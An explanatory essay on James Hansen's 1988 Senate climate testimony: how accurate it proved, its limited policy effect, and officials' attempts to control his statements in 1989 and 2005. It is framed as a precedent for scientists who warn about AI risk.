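# James Hansen's 1988 Senate testimony as a model for scientists warning of AI risk

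## What did James Hansen tell the Senate in June 1988, and was he right?

James Hansen is an American climatologist who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies (GISS), a climate research centre in New York, from 1981 to 2013. On 23 June 1988 he told the US Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee that the planet was warming, that he could link the warming to the greenhouse effect with high confidence, and that it had begun to change the odds of a hot summer. The New York Times reported his testimony on its front page, and many writers date the start of the American political argument over global warming to that day. People who warn Congress about advanced artificial intelligence now cite the testimony as a precedent.

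The greenhouse effect was old science by 1988. Carbon dioxide, methane and a few other gases let sunlight through but absorb some of the heat that the Earth's surface gives off, so adding more of them warms the surface. Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the air, which by 1988 held about 25 percent more of it than before the industrial revolution, according to the Associated Press (1988) story on the hearing. The concentration has risen from roughly 353 parts per million in 1989 to 430 in 2026, according to All Our Yesterdays' *May 8, 1989 Bush administration exposed gagging climate scientist James Hansen* (2026). The historian Spencer Weart writes in his online history for the American Institute of Physics that climate modellers were already quite confident before 1988 that several degrees of warming would come within the 21st century. They disagreed about how fast it would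 come and whether it could already be seen in thermometer readings.

### The hearings before, and the summer of 1988

Hansen had told the Senate much of this before. *Accommodating Climate Change Science* (Besel, 2013) compares his 1988 testimony with his testimony of June 1986 and November 1987. In 1986 Hansen began with what climate models could and could not do, then showed maps so quickly that Senator John Chafee asked him to slow down and explain what the green meant. In 1987 he again spent more time on method than on results. Besel searched for newspaper stories that mentioned Hansen and found one in the Washington Post for the first hearing and none for the second. The New York Times did cover the 1986 hearing, and *Swifter Warming of Globe Foreseen* (Shabecoff, 1986) reported that senators and scientists there thought the danger had gone from hypothetical to imminent.

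In 1988 Hansen put his conclusions first and cut most of the qualifications, and Besel attributes much of the difference in attention to those changes. But the weather had also changed. The farm belt was in drought, the Mississippi was so low that barges ran aground, and Washington reached 98°F (37°C) on the day of the hearing. Besel acknowledges that the heat helped. Three speeches are too few to separate the effect of Hansen's wording from the effect of the drought.

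Some of the timing was deliberate. Hansen later recalled a conversation after the rainy November hearing about holding the next one in summer. The climatologist Stephen Schneider wrote in a 1989 book that Senator Timothy Wirth of Colorado, who presided, had picked 23 June months ahead because it was the anniversary of Washington's hottest recorded day. The Washington Post concluded in 2015 that a bill's timetable had set the date and the heat was a coincidence. David Lipsky collects these accounts in "The Home of Donna Reed," a chapter of source notes to *The Parrot and the Igloo*, his history of climate denial, and sides with Schneider.

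Lipsky also includes a better-known story that Wirth's side opened the hearing room's windows the night before so that the air conditioning would fail and the witnesses would sweat on camera. Wirth himself told the story to the PBS programme Frontline in 2007, but by 2015 he was saying it was untrue. Lipsky takes the retraction as a sign of how poisonous climate politics had become, but that is a guess about Wirth's motive. Because Wirth retracted the story, and the earliest version Lipsky cites dates from nineteen years after the hearing, it is not safe to repeat as fact. Nobody disputes that Wirth moved Hansen to the front of the witness list.

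### Three conclusions

The transcript of Hansen's testimony in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (Hansen, 1988) is about two pages long. His first conclusion was that the Earth was warmer in 1988 than at any time in about a century of instrumental records. The four warmest years had all been in the 1980s, and he expected 1988 to be warmer still unless there was "a remarkable and improbable cooling". He was right, and the record has been broken many times since. Columbia Climate School's *James Hansen's Climate Warning, 30 Years Later* (2018) lists new records in 1990, 1998, 2010, 2014, 2015 and 2016.

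Hansen's second conclusion was that the warming was now large enough to attribute to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence".

Hansen's third point was that hot summers were becoming more likely. He defined "hot" summers as the hottest third of those from 1950 to 1980, so the chance of a hot summer in that period was 33 percent. In his model's simulations, the chance in Washington rose to between 55 and 70 percent by the 1990s. For the late 1980s, he estimated roughly 40 to 60 percent. He thought an ordinary person would notice a shift of that size.

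### What the 99 percent measured

Hansen's well-known 99 percent figure referred to detection, a step in the middle of the second argument. Climate scientists distinguish detection, which means showing that a change is larger than chance variation would produce, from attribution, which means showing what caused it.

The arithmetic is short. Global temperature wobbles from year to year without any outside push, and the typical size of the wobble around its 30-year average, the standard deviation, was 0.13°C. That figure comes from Hansen (2021), in *1988*, a draft chapter of his memoirs. By 1988 the temperature stood about 0.4°C above the 1950–1980 average:

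0.4 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 3.1 standard deviations

If temperature fluctuations follow a bell curve, a departure that large in either direction would occur by chance about once in 500 tries. Hansen said the probability was about 1 percent and that the warming was therefore a real trend "with 99 percent confidence". On his own assumptions he was cautious, since a departure of 0.34°C would have been enough to justify that confidence.

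The assumptions were the weak part, because thirty years of data reveal little about natural temperature swings that last for decades. If the true standard deviation had been 0.2°C instead of 0.13°C, the same warming would have been only two standard deviations from the mean, and chance would have produced it about one time in twenty.

Even a perfect calculation of this kind can show only that the warming was unlikely to be chance. It can't identify the cause, because a brightening sun would have given the same result. Hansen had other evidence about the cause. Satellite measurements since the late 1970s showed that the sun's output had changed little, and the two big volcanic eruptions of the period had each cooled the planet for only a few years. The observed warming was about as large as his model predicted from greenhouse gases. The upper atmosphere also seemed to be cooling while the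 ground warmed, which greenhouse gases would cause but a brighter sun would not. He told the senators that finer signs like this one were "at best just beginning to emerge" and that he needed more data. He did not give a percentage for how likely greenhouse gases were to be the cause.

Hansen did not say how certain he was about the cause of the warming as a percentage, but the press reported that he had. Shabecoff wrote in a front-page New York Times story that Hansen was 99 percent certain that a buildup of carbon dioxide and other gases had caused it. The Associated Press reported "only a 1 percent chance that he is wrong" in blaming man-made gases. Experts made the same mistake. Stephen Schneider attached the 99 percent to the greenhouse explanation in *Global Warming*, the text of his testimony to a House subcommittee in May 1989, and Gavin Schmidt, Hansen's successor at GISS, did the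 same thirty years later.

Hansen is partly to blame. In the testimony he used the 1 percent to support his argument about cause, saying that because a chance warming of this size was so unlikely, its agreement with the expected greenhouse effect was of "considerable significance". After the hearing he told reporters that it was time to "stop waffling so much" and say that the greenhouse effect was here. In his memoir he says that Shabecoff's story in the Times accurately conveyed what he meant, which would mean that he intended to claim more than he had calculated.

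### The drought he did not blame on warming

Hansen was careful about the drought, at least in his main statement. He said the greenhouse effect made heat waves and droughts in the Southeast and Midwest more likely, but that no one could blame a specific drought on it. Syukuro Manabe, a climate modeller on the same panel, thought natural fluctuation was the more likely explanation for that summer's drought. The Associated Press led with this point. Shabecoff's article, reprinted on the energy blog MasterResource, included the same caution and mentioned that some scientists still attributed the recent warmth to natural fluctuations.

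By Hansen's account, most news stories, including those on television, wrongly reported that he had blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect, and his local New Jersey paper said so in a subheading. Three days later he took a pair of large dice onto a Sunday television programme. One die represented the climate of 1951–1980 and had two red faces for hot summers. The other represented the climate at the end of the century and had four. One hot summer, like one throw of a die, can't show that the odds have changed, but people would notice over enough summers.

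Hansen had also made the misreading easier. Near the end of his statement, he said his model tended to produce hot summers in the Southeast and Midwest because the Atlantic off the US coast warmed more slowly than the land, which raised pressure along the coast and sent warm air north. The model had no working ocean currents, and its grid of eight by ten degrees was far too coarse for such a regional claim. In his memoir, he calls the remark a mistake.

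### What other climate scientists objected to

Hansen's claim drew objections even before he testified. On the morning of the hearing, he was still writing his statement during a meeting at NASA headquarters when Ichtiaque Rasool, the chief scientist of NASA's Earth science programme, told the room that "no respectable scientist" would claim to have already detected man-made warming. Hansen replied that he knew a scientist who was about to make that claim.

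Jerome Namias, whom Hansen calls the country's most respected weather forecaster, was angry about the drought and insisted it had nothing to do with the greenhouse effect. When colleagues at a National Academy of Sciences meeting pointed out that Hansen had not blamed the drought on warming, Namias said he had seen Hansen do so on television. The geochemist Wallace Broecker phoned Hansen to ask for a written clarification to read aloud, but Hansen refused. He thought nothing he could honestly write would satisfy Namias, and he feared that admitting even a small flaw would get into the news and undo the good of the testimony. The second reason was political, and because of it he left uncorrected a mistake he privately recognised.

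That autumn Kevin Trenberth and colleagues at the National Center for Atmospheric Research traced the drought to unusually cool water in the equatorial Pacific, which had pushed storms away from the United States. The press reported that the greenhouse effect was not to blame. Schneider called this an artificial debate, because neither Hansen nor any other qualified scientist he knew of had said that the greenhouse effect caused the drought. Trenberth's group also wrote that greenhouse warming could make drought more likely.

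The temperature record was a more serious problem, because cities had grown up around many thermometers and warmed them. GISS had tried to correct for this, but when Tom Karl, a government climatologist, checked its figures against a large set of rural stations, he and a British colleague found that GISS had overstated the past century's warming in the United States by about 0.3°C. Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the University of Virginia, suggested in the Washington Post that there might have been little or no global warming. Schneider calculated that even if the whole world's record were as biased as the American one, which he thought a very conservative assumption, the estimate of the century's warming would fall only from 0.8°C to about 0.5°C.

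Nobody in these exchanges seems to have applied the correction to Hansen's 99 percent claim. Shrinking his 0.4°C in the same proportion leaves 0.25°C, a little under two standard deviations, which would not have passed his test. This is a worst case, since Karl himself doubted that the bias was anywhere near as large as the global warming. Still, it shows how much Hansen's claim depended on the quality of the data.

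Hansen's own technical paper was also more guarded than his testimony, so colleagues who read both had grounds for complaint. In the paper, published that August in the *Journal of Geophysical Research*, he and seven co-authors wrote that they could not yet be certain the greenhouse effect had caused the warmth of the 1980s. ThePrint's *There was a warning about climate change in 1988. It was right*, a Bloomberg column from early 2020, points out the difference.

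On 2 June 1989 the journal *Science* ran an article by its reporter Richard Kerr titled "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". *June 2, 1989* (2022), from the climate history site All Our Yesterdays, calls it a good summary of scientific opinion with a bad title. Schneider's testimony from the month before suggests why the title misleads. He disagreed with Hansen mostly about how soon scientists could say they had detected the greenhouse signal, and thought it would take another decade or possibly two to be sure. But he regarded the greenhouse effect as beyond question, rated several degrees of warming within 50 years "a better-than-even bet", and favoured acting at once.

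A few dissenters went much further. Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in *Global Warming*, an essay from around 1992, that he could find "no substantive basis" for the popular warming scenarios. He objected to the forecast, which later temperatures could test.

### Was the signal really there in 1988?

Schmidt revisited the question in RealClimate's *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (2018). He used a newer GISS model to simulate the 20th century with only natural influences, such as volcanoes and the sun, and compared the results with measured temperatures. From about 1978, the measurements lie outside the simulated range. Schmidt then doubled the estimate of natural variability, in case the model understated it. Every year after 1985 was still more than three standard deviations warmer than the simulation. This answers the worry about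 slow natural swings fairly well, though it relies on a model to estimate what the climate would have done without human influence.

So Hansen was right that the warming had exceeded natural variability, though he claimed this more confidently than his evidence allowed, as his critics said. Schmidt concedes as much when he describes Hansen as "going out on a little bit of a limb". The field as a whole took until 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate.

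### Scenarios A, B and C

Hansen also showed the senators projections, which are easier to check. Each one combined an assumption about future greenhouse gas emissions with a model's estimate of the warming that would follow. Hansen's group could not know how much people would emit, so it ran the model for three scenarios. Scenario A assumed emissions would keep growing at the rates of the 1970s and 1980s. Scenario B assumed slower growth, so that the gases added the same amount of extra heating each year. Scenario C assumed what Hansen called draconian cuts, with no net growth in the gases after 2000. He and his co-authors called B "perhaps the most plausible".

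RealClimate gives the trends from 1984, about when the group ran the simulations, to 2017. The last column compares the heating, or forcing, that each scenario assumed with later estimates of the actual forcing.

| Scenario | Projected warming per decade | Assumed forcing against actual |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33°C | almost double |
| B | 0.28°C | 20–30% too high |
| C | 0.16°C | about 40% too low |
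| Observed | 0.19–0.21°C | – |

The actual outcome fell between B and C. Taken at face value, B overpredicted warming by roughly a third to a half, and critics have emphasized that error. Michaels went further when he testified to Congress in 1998. He showed the 1988 graph with B and C erased, leaving only A, and told members that the forecast had been wrong by 300 percent.

Most of scenario B's error comes from its emissions assumptions. Hansen's group got carbon dioxide about right but set methane and nitrous oxide too high. Above all, it overestimated chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant and spray-can gases that also destroy ozone. The group designed the scenarios in 1983, four years before governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. Schmidt finds that the CFC error alone accounts for almost all of B's excess forcing, because the other errors roughly cancel.

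Reducing Scenario B's trend by those 20 to 30 percent gives 0.20 to 0.22°C per decade, within about a hundredth of a degree of the measurements. Zeke Hausfather and three co-authors, including Schmidt, made a similar correction more formally in *Geophysical Research Letters*. ThePrint reports that they found the 1988 model's results consistent with observations once they accounted for the greenhouse gases people actually emitted. They also checked 15 other forecasts published between 1970 and 2007, and all but three showed skill in predicting temperature from greenhouse gas levels.

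Hansen's model was also somewhat too sensitive to carbon dioxide, though this was a smaller error. Its climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, was 4.2°C. Schmidt estimates that about 3.6°C would have fitted better, but warns that warming over a few decades is not strictly proportional to the eventual warming. In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

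Judgments of Hansen's forecasts have also depended on when people made them. Around 2012, after a decade in which global temperature had barely risen, the forecasts seemed to be failing, and Schmidt recalls his colleagues looking for explanations. Three record years in a row followed. By NASA's figures, 2024 was 1.28°C above the 1951–1980 average, which is roughly three times the warming Hansen reported in 1988 and close to ten times the standard deviation he used.

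The evidence that people caused the warming is also stronger now. In 2021 the IPCC called human influence unequivocal and estimated that people had caused about 1.07°C of warming between the late 19th century and the 2010s, practically all of the observed rise. It also found that hot extremes had become more frequent over most land areas since the 1950s, mainly because of human influence. That finding supports the direction of Hansen's third conclusion, though not the particular odds he gave for Washington.

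## Did the testimony change climate policy?

Hansen's testimony helped make global warming a national political issue, and the alarm that summer helped win a large federal research programme. No law limiting carbon dioxide followed, and the world now emits over 70 percent more of it each year than in 1988. Political scientists would call Hansen's achievement agenda-setting, which means getting the public and lawmakers to pay attention to an issue, and that attention can last for decades without leading to a law.

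### Attention

Before the summer of 1988, the greenhouse effect ranked low among Americans' environmental worries. In a Roper poll from the preceding winter, reported in a National Academies Press volume, 33 percent called it very serious, placing it 24th out of 28 environmental hazards.

American newspapers published about ten times as many articles on global warming in 1988 as in 1987, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026), a chapter of Weart's online history. By September, 58 percent of Americans recalled hearing or reading about the greenhouse effect. The figure had been 38 percent in 1981 and only 40 percent in 1987, according to *Setting The Agenda On Global Warming*, Dunwoody's summary of a 1995 study by the communication researcher Craig Trumbo. The figure later reached 86 percent.

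Concern grew less than awareness did. In Trumbo's data, usually 5 to 9 percent of respondents named global warming as the most important environmental problem, and the share peaked at 12 percent in November 1989. Coverage and concern peaked together in 1989 and 1990, then declined through 1992, the last year of his data.

News coverage later rose again. *Climate change and journalistic norms* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2007) found 4,887 articles on climate change in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2004, with peaks in 1990, 1992, 1997, 2001–02 and 2004. The 1992 and 1997 peaks coincided with United Nations climate meetings. But more coverage did not always teach people much. Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, surveyed Americans before and after the heavy coverage of late 1997. The share who said they knew at least a moderate amount about global warming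 rose from 42 to 44 percent, which is within the margin of error. Coverage has fallen again since 2021, though a researcher quoted in Report Earth's *The worrying question about climate journalism right now* says it remains above its pre-2020 level.

Hansen probably did not cause the 1988 jump alone. The New York Times had put his research on its front page in 1981, and awareness of the greenhouse effect rose by only two percentage points over the next six years. Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, argues that scientists' claims drew little notice until the drought frightened people, and that interest faded as the fear did. Boykoff and Boykoff list Hansen as one of five causes, along with the drought, a speech by the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher, the founding of the IPCC and a conference in Toronto. The drought made people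 ready to listen, and reporters could quote Hansen, a government scientist, saying that the warming had begun.

### Institutions

Congress passed a climate law six months before Hansen testified, although popular accounts often say climate politics began with him. *Global Warming Twenty Years Later* (2008), by the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, wrongly states that discussion of the subject in 1988 was "confined mainly to scientific journals".

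Senator Joe Biden introduced that law, the Global Climate Protection Act, and President Ronald Reagan signed it on 22 December 1987 as part of a State Department bill. The act, preserved in the U.S. Code, made it national policy to look for ways to slow the build-up of greenhouse gases and to work toward international agreements. It required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to propose a national climate policy but did not limit emissions. In a *Statement of Administration Policy* on the Senate version, Reagan had asked Congress to drop a proposed climate task force because it would duplicate existing bodies, and the final act did not include one. Weart notes in his history for the American Institute of Physics that a carbon tax was already under serious study in early 1988, before the hot weather.

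The IPCC also had earlier origins. Franz (1997) reports in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* that proposals for it were circulating in 1987. She examines a 1985 meeting in Villach, Austria, where an international group of scientists called for urgent action. In her view, the scientists' findings were not especially new, but they drew stronger political conclusions from them, partly because governments were making progress on ozone. The US government then proposed a panel under government control. Weart explains that officials who doubted global warming distrusted independent scientists and welcomed a slow process, while those who worried about it expected official reports to build pressure for action. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist then at the Environmental Defense Fund, has called the IPCC partly the result of "a miscalculation by the Reagan Administration".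 Hansen's 1988 testimony can't have prompted the 1987 proposals, and Weart gives Hansen no part in founding the panel.

The Toronto conference opened on 27 June 1988, four days after the hearing, and called for a 20 percent cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Its organisers had planned it long before, but the hearing and the heat brought it a larger audience. Weart writes that reporters unexpectedly arrived in large numbers.

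Hansen's influence is easier to see in what American politicians did that summer. Members of Congress introduced about 32 climate bills during 1988, and on 31 August presidential candidate George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". *Hansen to Congress* (Craig, 2008) credits Hansen with prompting both, and Grist (2018) also ties Bush's promise to him. Weart gives more weight to public concern and the heat in Washington. Boykoff and Boykoff add that it was an election year and that even conservatives such as Thatcher were worried, although she did not give her speech until 27 September, after Bush's. The timing is equally consistent with Hansen or the drought having prompted the politicians to act.

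Bush did little to keep the promise. His chief of staff, John Sununu, thought the warming forecasts were alarmist and blocked action, and by the end of 1989 Bush was stressing scientific doubts and economic risks. Both sides could accept research, and in 1990 Congress passed the Global Change Research Act, which set up a permanent federal research programme and required regular national assessments of the effects of climate change. The programme's annual budget passed $1 billion in 1991 and reached $1.8 billion by 1995, though some of this was existing money that agencies had relabelled. Officials had been planning such a programme for years, but Weart credits the public anxiety of 1988 with forcing politicians to do something visible. He calls stronger research the only solid result of the period's concern about climate. The farm law of 1990 also had a climate chapter, which farmdoc daily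 (2022), an agricultural policy site at the University of Illinois, traces to the drought.

In 1992 Bush signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro, under which later climate treaties were negotiated. Its signatories agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Industrial countries were to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but this target was not binding, because Bush had refused to go to Rio until negotiators dropped binding targets. Four years of diplomacy and the IPCC's first report came between Hansen's testimony and the convention, so the link between them is loose, although Grist presents the convention as a sequel to the testimony.

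### Emissions and American law

The Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers that tracks emissions, estimated that fossil fuels and cement released about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, up from about 22 billion in 1988. Emissions rose far above the level the Toronto conference had asked for. They might have grown even faster without Hansen's testimony, so the increase does not prove that the testimony had no effect.

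China alone accounts for more than half of the increase in global emissions. American emissions peaked in the mid-2000s and have since fallen to roughly their 1988 level, partly because power companies replaced coal with cheaper natural gas. Even a strict American law in 1989 could therefore have prevented only part of the global increase, unless it had also led other countries to act or made clean energy cheaper sooner.

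No such law passed. In 1993 President Bill Clinton proposed a tax on fuels according to their energy content, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). The House narrowly passed it, but it failed in the Senate after industry opposed it and committees filled it with exemptions. Congress instead raised the petrol tax by 4.3 cents a gallon. Republicans campaigned against the BTU tax in 1994 and won both chambers, and Weart writes that Democrats long remembered how much the tax had hurt them.

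In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol, which governments agreed that December, set limits only for industrial countries, and Clinton never submitted it for ratification. The Senate rejected a weak emissions trading bill by 55 votes to 43 in 2003. In 2009 the House passed a cap on emissions, but the Senate never voted on it.

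Legal Planet's *Yes, Virginia, There Are Federal Climate Laws* (2024) describes how regulation came instead through the Clean Air Act of 1970, which the Supreme Court interpreted as giving the EPA power over greenhouse gases. That interpretation allowed a president to set emission limits without Congress and the next president to remove them.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest American climate law, offered about $370 billion, mostly in tax credits for solar and wind power, electric cars and other clean technology, but set no general limit on carbon dioxide. No Republican voted for it, and in July 2025 a Republican Congress repealed much of it. Credits for electric cars ended that September. Wind and solar projects lost theirs unless they began construction by July 2026 or were running by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power and batteries lasted longer.

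In April 2025 President Donald Trump's administration set back the research programme of 1990 by dismissing the hundreds of scientists who were writing the next national assessment. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave the 1992 climate convention. A month later the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for its limits on those gases, and opponents sued.

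### Why cuts did not follow

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway blame organised opposition. They argue that a small group of scientists, working with industry and conservative think tanks, exaggerated the uncertainty about global warming, as some of them had done earlier about tobacco smoke. There is good evidence that such a campaign existed. Dozens of corporations paid for the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied Congress and advertised to the public. Before the Kyoto meeting, industry spent $13 million on television advertisements against a treaty. Boykoff and Boykoff had earlier found that 52.7 percent of articles in leading newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural explanations of the warming, long after most climate scientists had stopped regarding them as equally likely. Hansen told Congress in 2008 that coal and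 oil companies had blocked progress by convincing the public that the basic science was in dispute.

It is harder to measure how many votes the campaign changed. Senators from coal states had reasons to oppose a carbon tax even if no one misled them about the science. American lobbying also can't explain why China built so many coal plants.

Nathaniel Rich argues in *Losing Earth* (The New York Times, 2019) that the world came close to acting before the opposition had fully organised. He calls the issue "unimpeachable, like support for veterans or small business", and says prominent Republicans were among those who wanted action. His account ends in November 1989 at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, where ministers from more than 60 countries considered a commitment to freeze emissions. At Sununu's urging, the American delegation had the commitment removed, with support from Britain, Japan and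 the Soviet Union.

Rich blames a general human reluctance to make sacrifices for the future. As soon as his article appeared, Naomi Klein replied that he had mistaken the free-market politics of the 1980s for human nature, and Robinson Meyer wrote in *The Atlantic* that Rich had put too little blame on the Republican Party and the oil industry. Weart's history supports their emphasis on politics. In 1981 Reagan's Energy Department withdrew funding it had promised Hansen, forcing him to lay off five people, and in 1983 Reagan's officials attacked an EPA report on warming as alarmist. It is also unclear whether a deal at Noordwijk would have held, since the Rio convention set a similar goal three years later and American emissions kept climbing.

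Jeffrey Heninger puts more of the blame on environmentalists' choices. In *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, he argues that they allied themselves with Al Gore and the Democrats when they could also have cultivated rising Republicans. As late as 1995, he says, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism. He also thinks that badly designed measures did lasting harm when they failed, and his best example is the BTU tax. Because it taxed energy content, it would have given power companies little reason to switch from coal to natural gas, even though coal releases nearly twice as much carbon dioxide for the same heat.

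Partisanship explains the 2022 act and its repeal well, but it explains the 1997 Senate vote poorly, because every Democrat who voted sided with the Republicans. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, was a lead sponsor of the resolution. Environmentalists may also have had fewer opportunities than Heninger suggests. Weart dates the change in congressional hearings to about 1990, when Republicans began repeatedly calling the same few sceptical scientists to testify. Heninger also warns against drawing too many lessons from one movement.

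The cost of replacing fossil fuels underlies all of these explanations, and a comparison with the ozone layer shows how much it mattered. Scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, industry denied that its chemicals were to blame, and governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Refrigerant makers could switch to substitutes and still make a profit. Diplomats then used the same approach for carbon dioxide, with a scientific panel followed by a treaty with targets. But CFCs were a small product line. *Merchants of Certainty*, a critical essay in the magazine Asterisk, notes that the world produced about 9 billion tons of coal and 35 billion barrels of oil in 2024, and that most people support climate policies in surveys but are unwilling to pay much for them.

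Cost alone did not determine policy everywhere. Britain has cut its domestic emissions by about half since 1990 using technology that was also available to Americans, so politics must account for some of the difference between the two countries. But high costs gave fossil fuel companies a reason to pay for opposition and politicians a reason to postpone action. They also made the rise in emissions much harder to stop in poorer countries, which needed more energy and had coal, so the price of clean energy may matter more than any treaty. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler told Grist in 2018 that the rapid fall in that price was the main hope of avoiding catastrophic climate change.

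### Did the testimony harm climate science?

*Merchants of Certainty* makes the more unusual charge that climate science, which had once helped people reason about uncertainty, became a campaign against doubt after Hansen's testimony. "Climate science as we know it began on June 23, 1988," according to the essay, because from then on the public knew the field mainly as the justification for international regulation. When treaties failed to reduce emissions, scientists and activists looked for firmer grounds for action. They promoted thresholds such as 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a limit Hansen pressed on the activist Bill McKibben in 2008. They also began calculating how much climate change had contributed to individual heat waves and floods, partly for use in lawsuits.

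Some of this criticism is fair. There is no sudden physical change at 350 parts per million. Scientists also felt pressure to sound certain at the time, and Schneider worried publicly about how to be both effective and honest.

The dates do not support giving the testimony such a large role. The Villach scientists had already tied their findings to policy in 1985, and most of the changes the essay objects to came after 2007. Hansen's caution about the 1988 drought was also close to the essay's position. The essay also understates what scientists have found since. In its latest assessment, the IPCC judged it likely that the share of tropical cyclones that were major had grown over the past four decades, and it had medium confidence that human influence had worsened droughts in some regions. The essay reports that the assessment found no major shifts in global hurricanes or droughts.

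The essay adds that the world was moving away from carbon faster before Hansen testified than after. Even if that is true, the testimony is a poor explanation for the slowdown. The essay credits the earlier progress to hydroelectric dams and nuclear plants, and American power companies had stopped ordering new reactors by the end of the 1970s.

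## How did officials try to control what Hansen said, and how free are AI researchers to speak?

In 1989 the White House budget office rewrote Hansen's testimony to the Senate, and in 2005 NASA's press office restricted his interviews. The New York Times reported both incidents, and the officials backed down each time. Researchers at AI companies don't need White House approval to testify, but their contracts, company shares and duty to protect trade secrets can limit what they say.

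### The budget office's edits of 1989

Federal employees who testify for their agencies first send their written statements to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that checks them against the president's policies. In May 1989 Hansen was due to tell a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore what climate models could and could not show. He planned to say that warming would intensify both droughts and heavy rain. OMB's changes arrived by fax on Friday 5 May, three days before the hearing. *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger* (Hansen, 2024), another draft chapter of his memoirs, sets the changes beside his own wording.

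One of OMB's edits concerned policy. Hansen had written that "there are many policy options which would reduce" the growth of carbon dioxide "and make good economic and environmental sense", whether or not anyone worried about the greenhouse effect. OMB changed this to say that "any policy options which should reduce" that growth "should make good economic and environmental sense", again regardless of the greenhouse effect. Hansen had been pointing out that worthwhile measures existed, but with the edit he would have been advising senators against any measure justified only by its benefit to the climate.

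The other two changes concerned the science. OMB added a first-person paragraph in which Hansen would stress that his results should be viewed as estimates from evolving models and "not as reliable predictions," although he had written in the same statement that his main conclusions were very unlikely to change as knowledge improved. OMB also inserted a sentence saying that nobody knew how much natural processes and human activities each contributed to the growth of greenhouse gases. Hansen objected through NASA, and OMB agreed only to exempt CFCs, which have no natural source.

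Reagan's budget office (OMB) had already made Hansen remove a recommendation for more climate research in 1987, according to the newspaper column *Economics still outweigh environmental woes* (Lewis, 1989). This time Hansen decided to expose the practice, so he left OMB's paragraph in his statement but sent Gore's office a fax suggesting that Gore ask him about it. Gore phoned that evening to propose an interview with the New York Times and warned that it might get Hansen into trouble, but Hansen said he thought he was in trouble anyway.

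Shabecoff's story ran on the front page the morning of the hearing. Gore had already accused officials of having "censored" the testimony, and a White House spokesman said he had no knowledge of the matter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gore Charges Censorship by White House*.

At the hearing Gore asked Hansen why he had contradicted himself, and Hansen replied that he had not written the paragraph. In the transcript, Hansen (1989), in *Climate Surprises*, he is much milder than Gore, who called forcing a scientist to change a conclusion "a form of science fraud". Hansen said that OMB had not changed his testimony very much and that he did not object to officials reviewing his statements on policy. He called the inserted sentence about natural processes scientifically correct, though he would not have added it himself. When Gore spoke of the truth, Hansen interrupted to say that he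 was giving his opinion. Jerry Mahlman, another climate modeller on the panel, put the odds of more extensive droughts in the middle of continents at about two in three, and Hansen thought they were much higher. The two scientists disagreed about how reliable the projections were, but Mahlman could express his own doubts, so OMB had no need to add doubts to Hansen's testimony.

OMB confirmed that it had altered the testimony. The White House said it wanted to avoid the appearance of policy disagreements within the administration, according to a 1995 account by Ian Rowlands quoted in All Our Yesterdays. Rich adds in *Losing Earth* that the president's press secretary blamed an official "five levels down from the top" and promised not to retaliate, and that OMB's director apologised to Gore in person the next day. Within the week the White House told its delegates at a meeting in Geneva to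 support talks on a climate treaty, which Sununu had been resisting.

The Christian Science Monitor editorial *Stop Playing Global-Warming Word Games* called OMB's edit "offensive" and silly, but also argued that Hansen claimed more certainty than the science allowed. The editors complained that the dispute had drawn attention to the wrong issue, and Hansen came to a similar view. All three television networks covered the censorship, but hardly anyone noticed what he had said about droughts and storms.

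### The press office's restrictions of 2005

Hansen went back to research and mostly stayed out of politics until the mid-2000s, when George W. Bush was president. On 6 December 2005 he told a meeting of the American Geophysical Union in San Francisco that two to three degrees of warming could eventually raise sea level by 25 metres. He said the world could avoid this by slowing the growth of emissions within the first quarter of the century. He also said that these were his own views and not NASA's. On the same day GISS posted temperature figures showing that 2005 was likely to be the warmest year on record, and ABC News and the Washington Post reported them.

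The fullest account of what followed is the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008), which drew on interviews with 59 witnesses and an examination of six computers. On 15 December David Mould and Dean Acosta, who ran the press office at NASA headquarters, telephoned the public affairs coordinator at GISS and said that nobody there should give an interview without headquarters' approval. Senior officials would have a "right of first refusal", meaning they could choose to give the interview themselves. GISS would also need approval for everything it posted on its website, and would have to report its scientists' speeches to headquarters. Mould said he was "tired of Jim Hansen trying to run an independent press operation". Headquarters made GISS take down the temperature data, then allowed it back the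 next day.

The press office had turned down an interview for Hansen only days before. A producer at a Boston National Public Radio (NPR) station had asked for him on 8 December, but George Deutsch, a 24-year-old press aide in his first government job, offered Hansen's superiors instead. The producer wanted only Hansen, so the interview did not take place. Another press officer warned GISS of "dire consequences" if Hansen went on air anyway.

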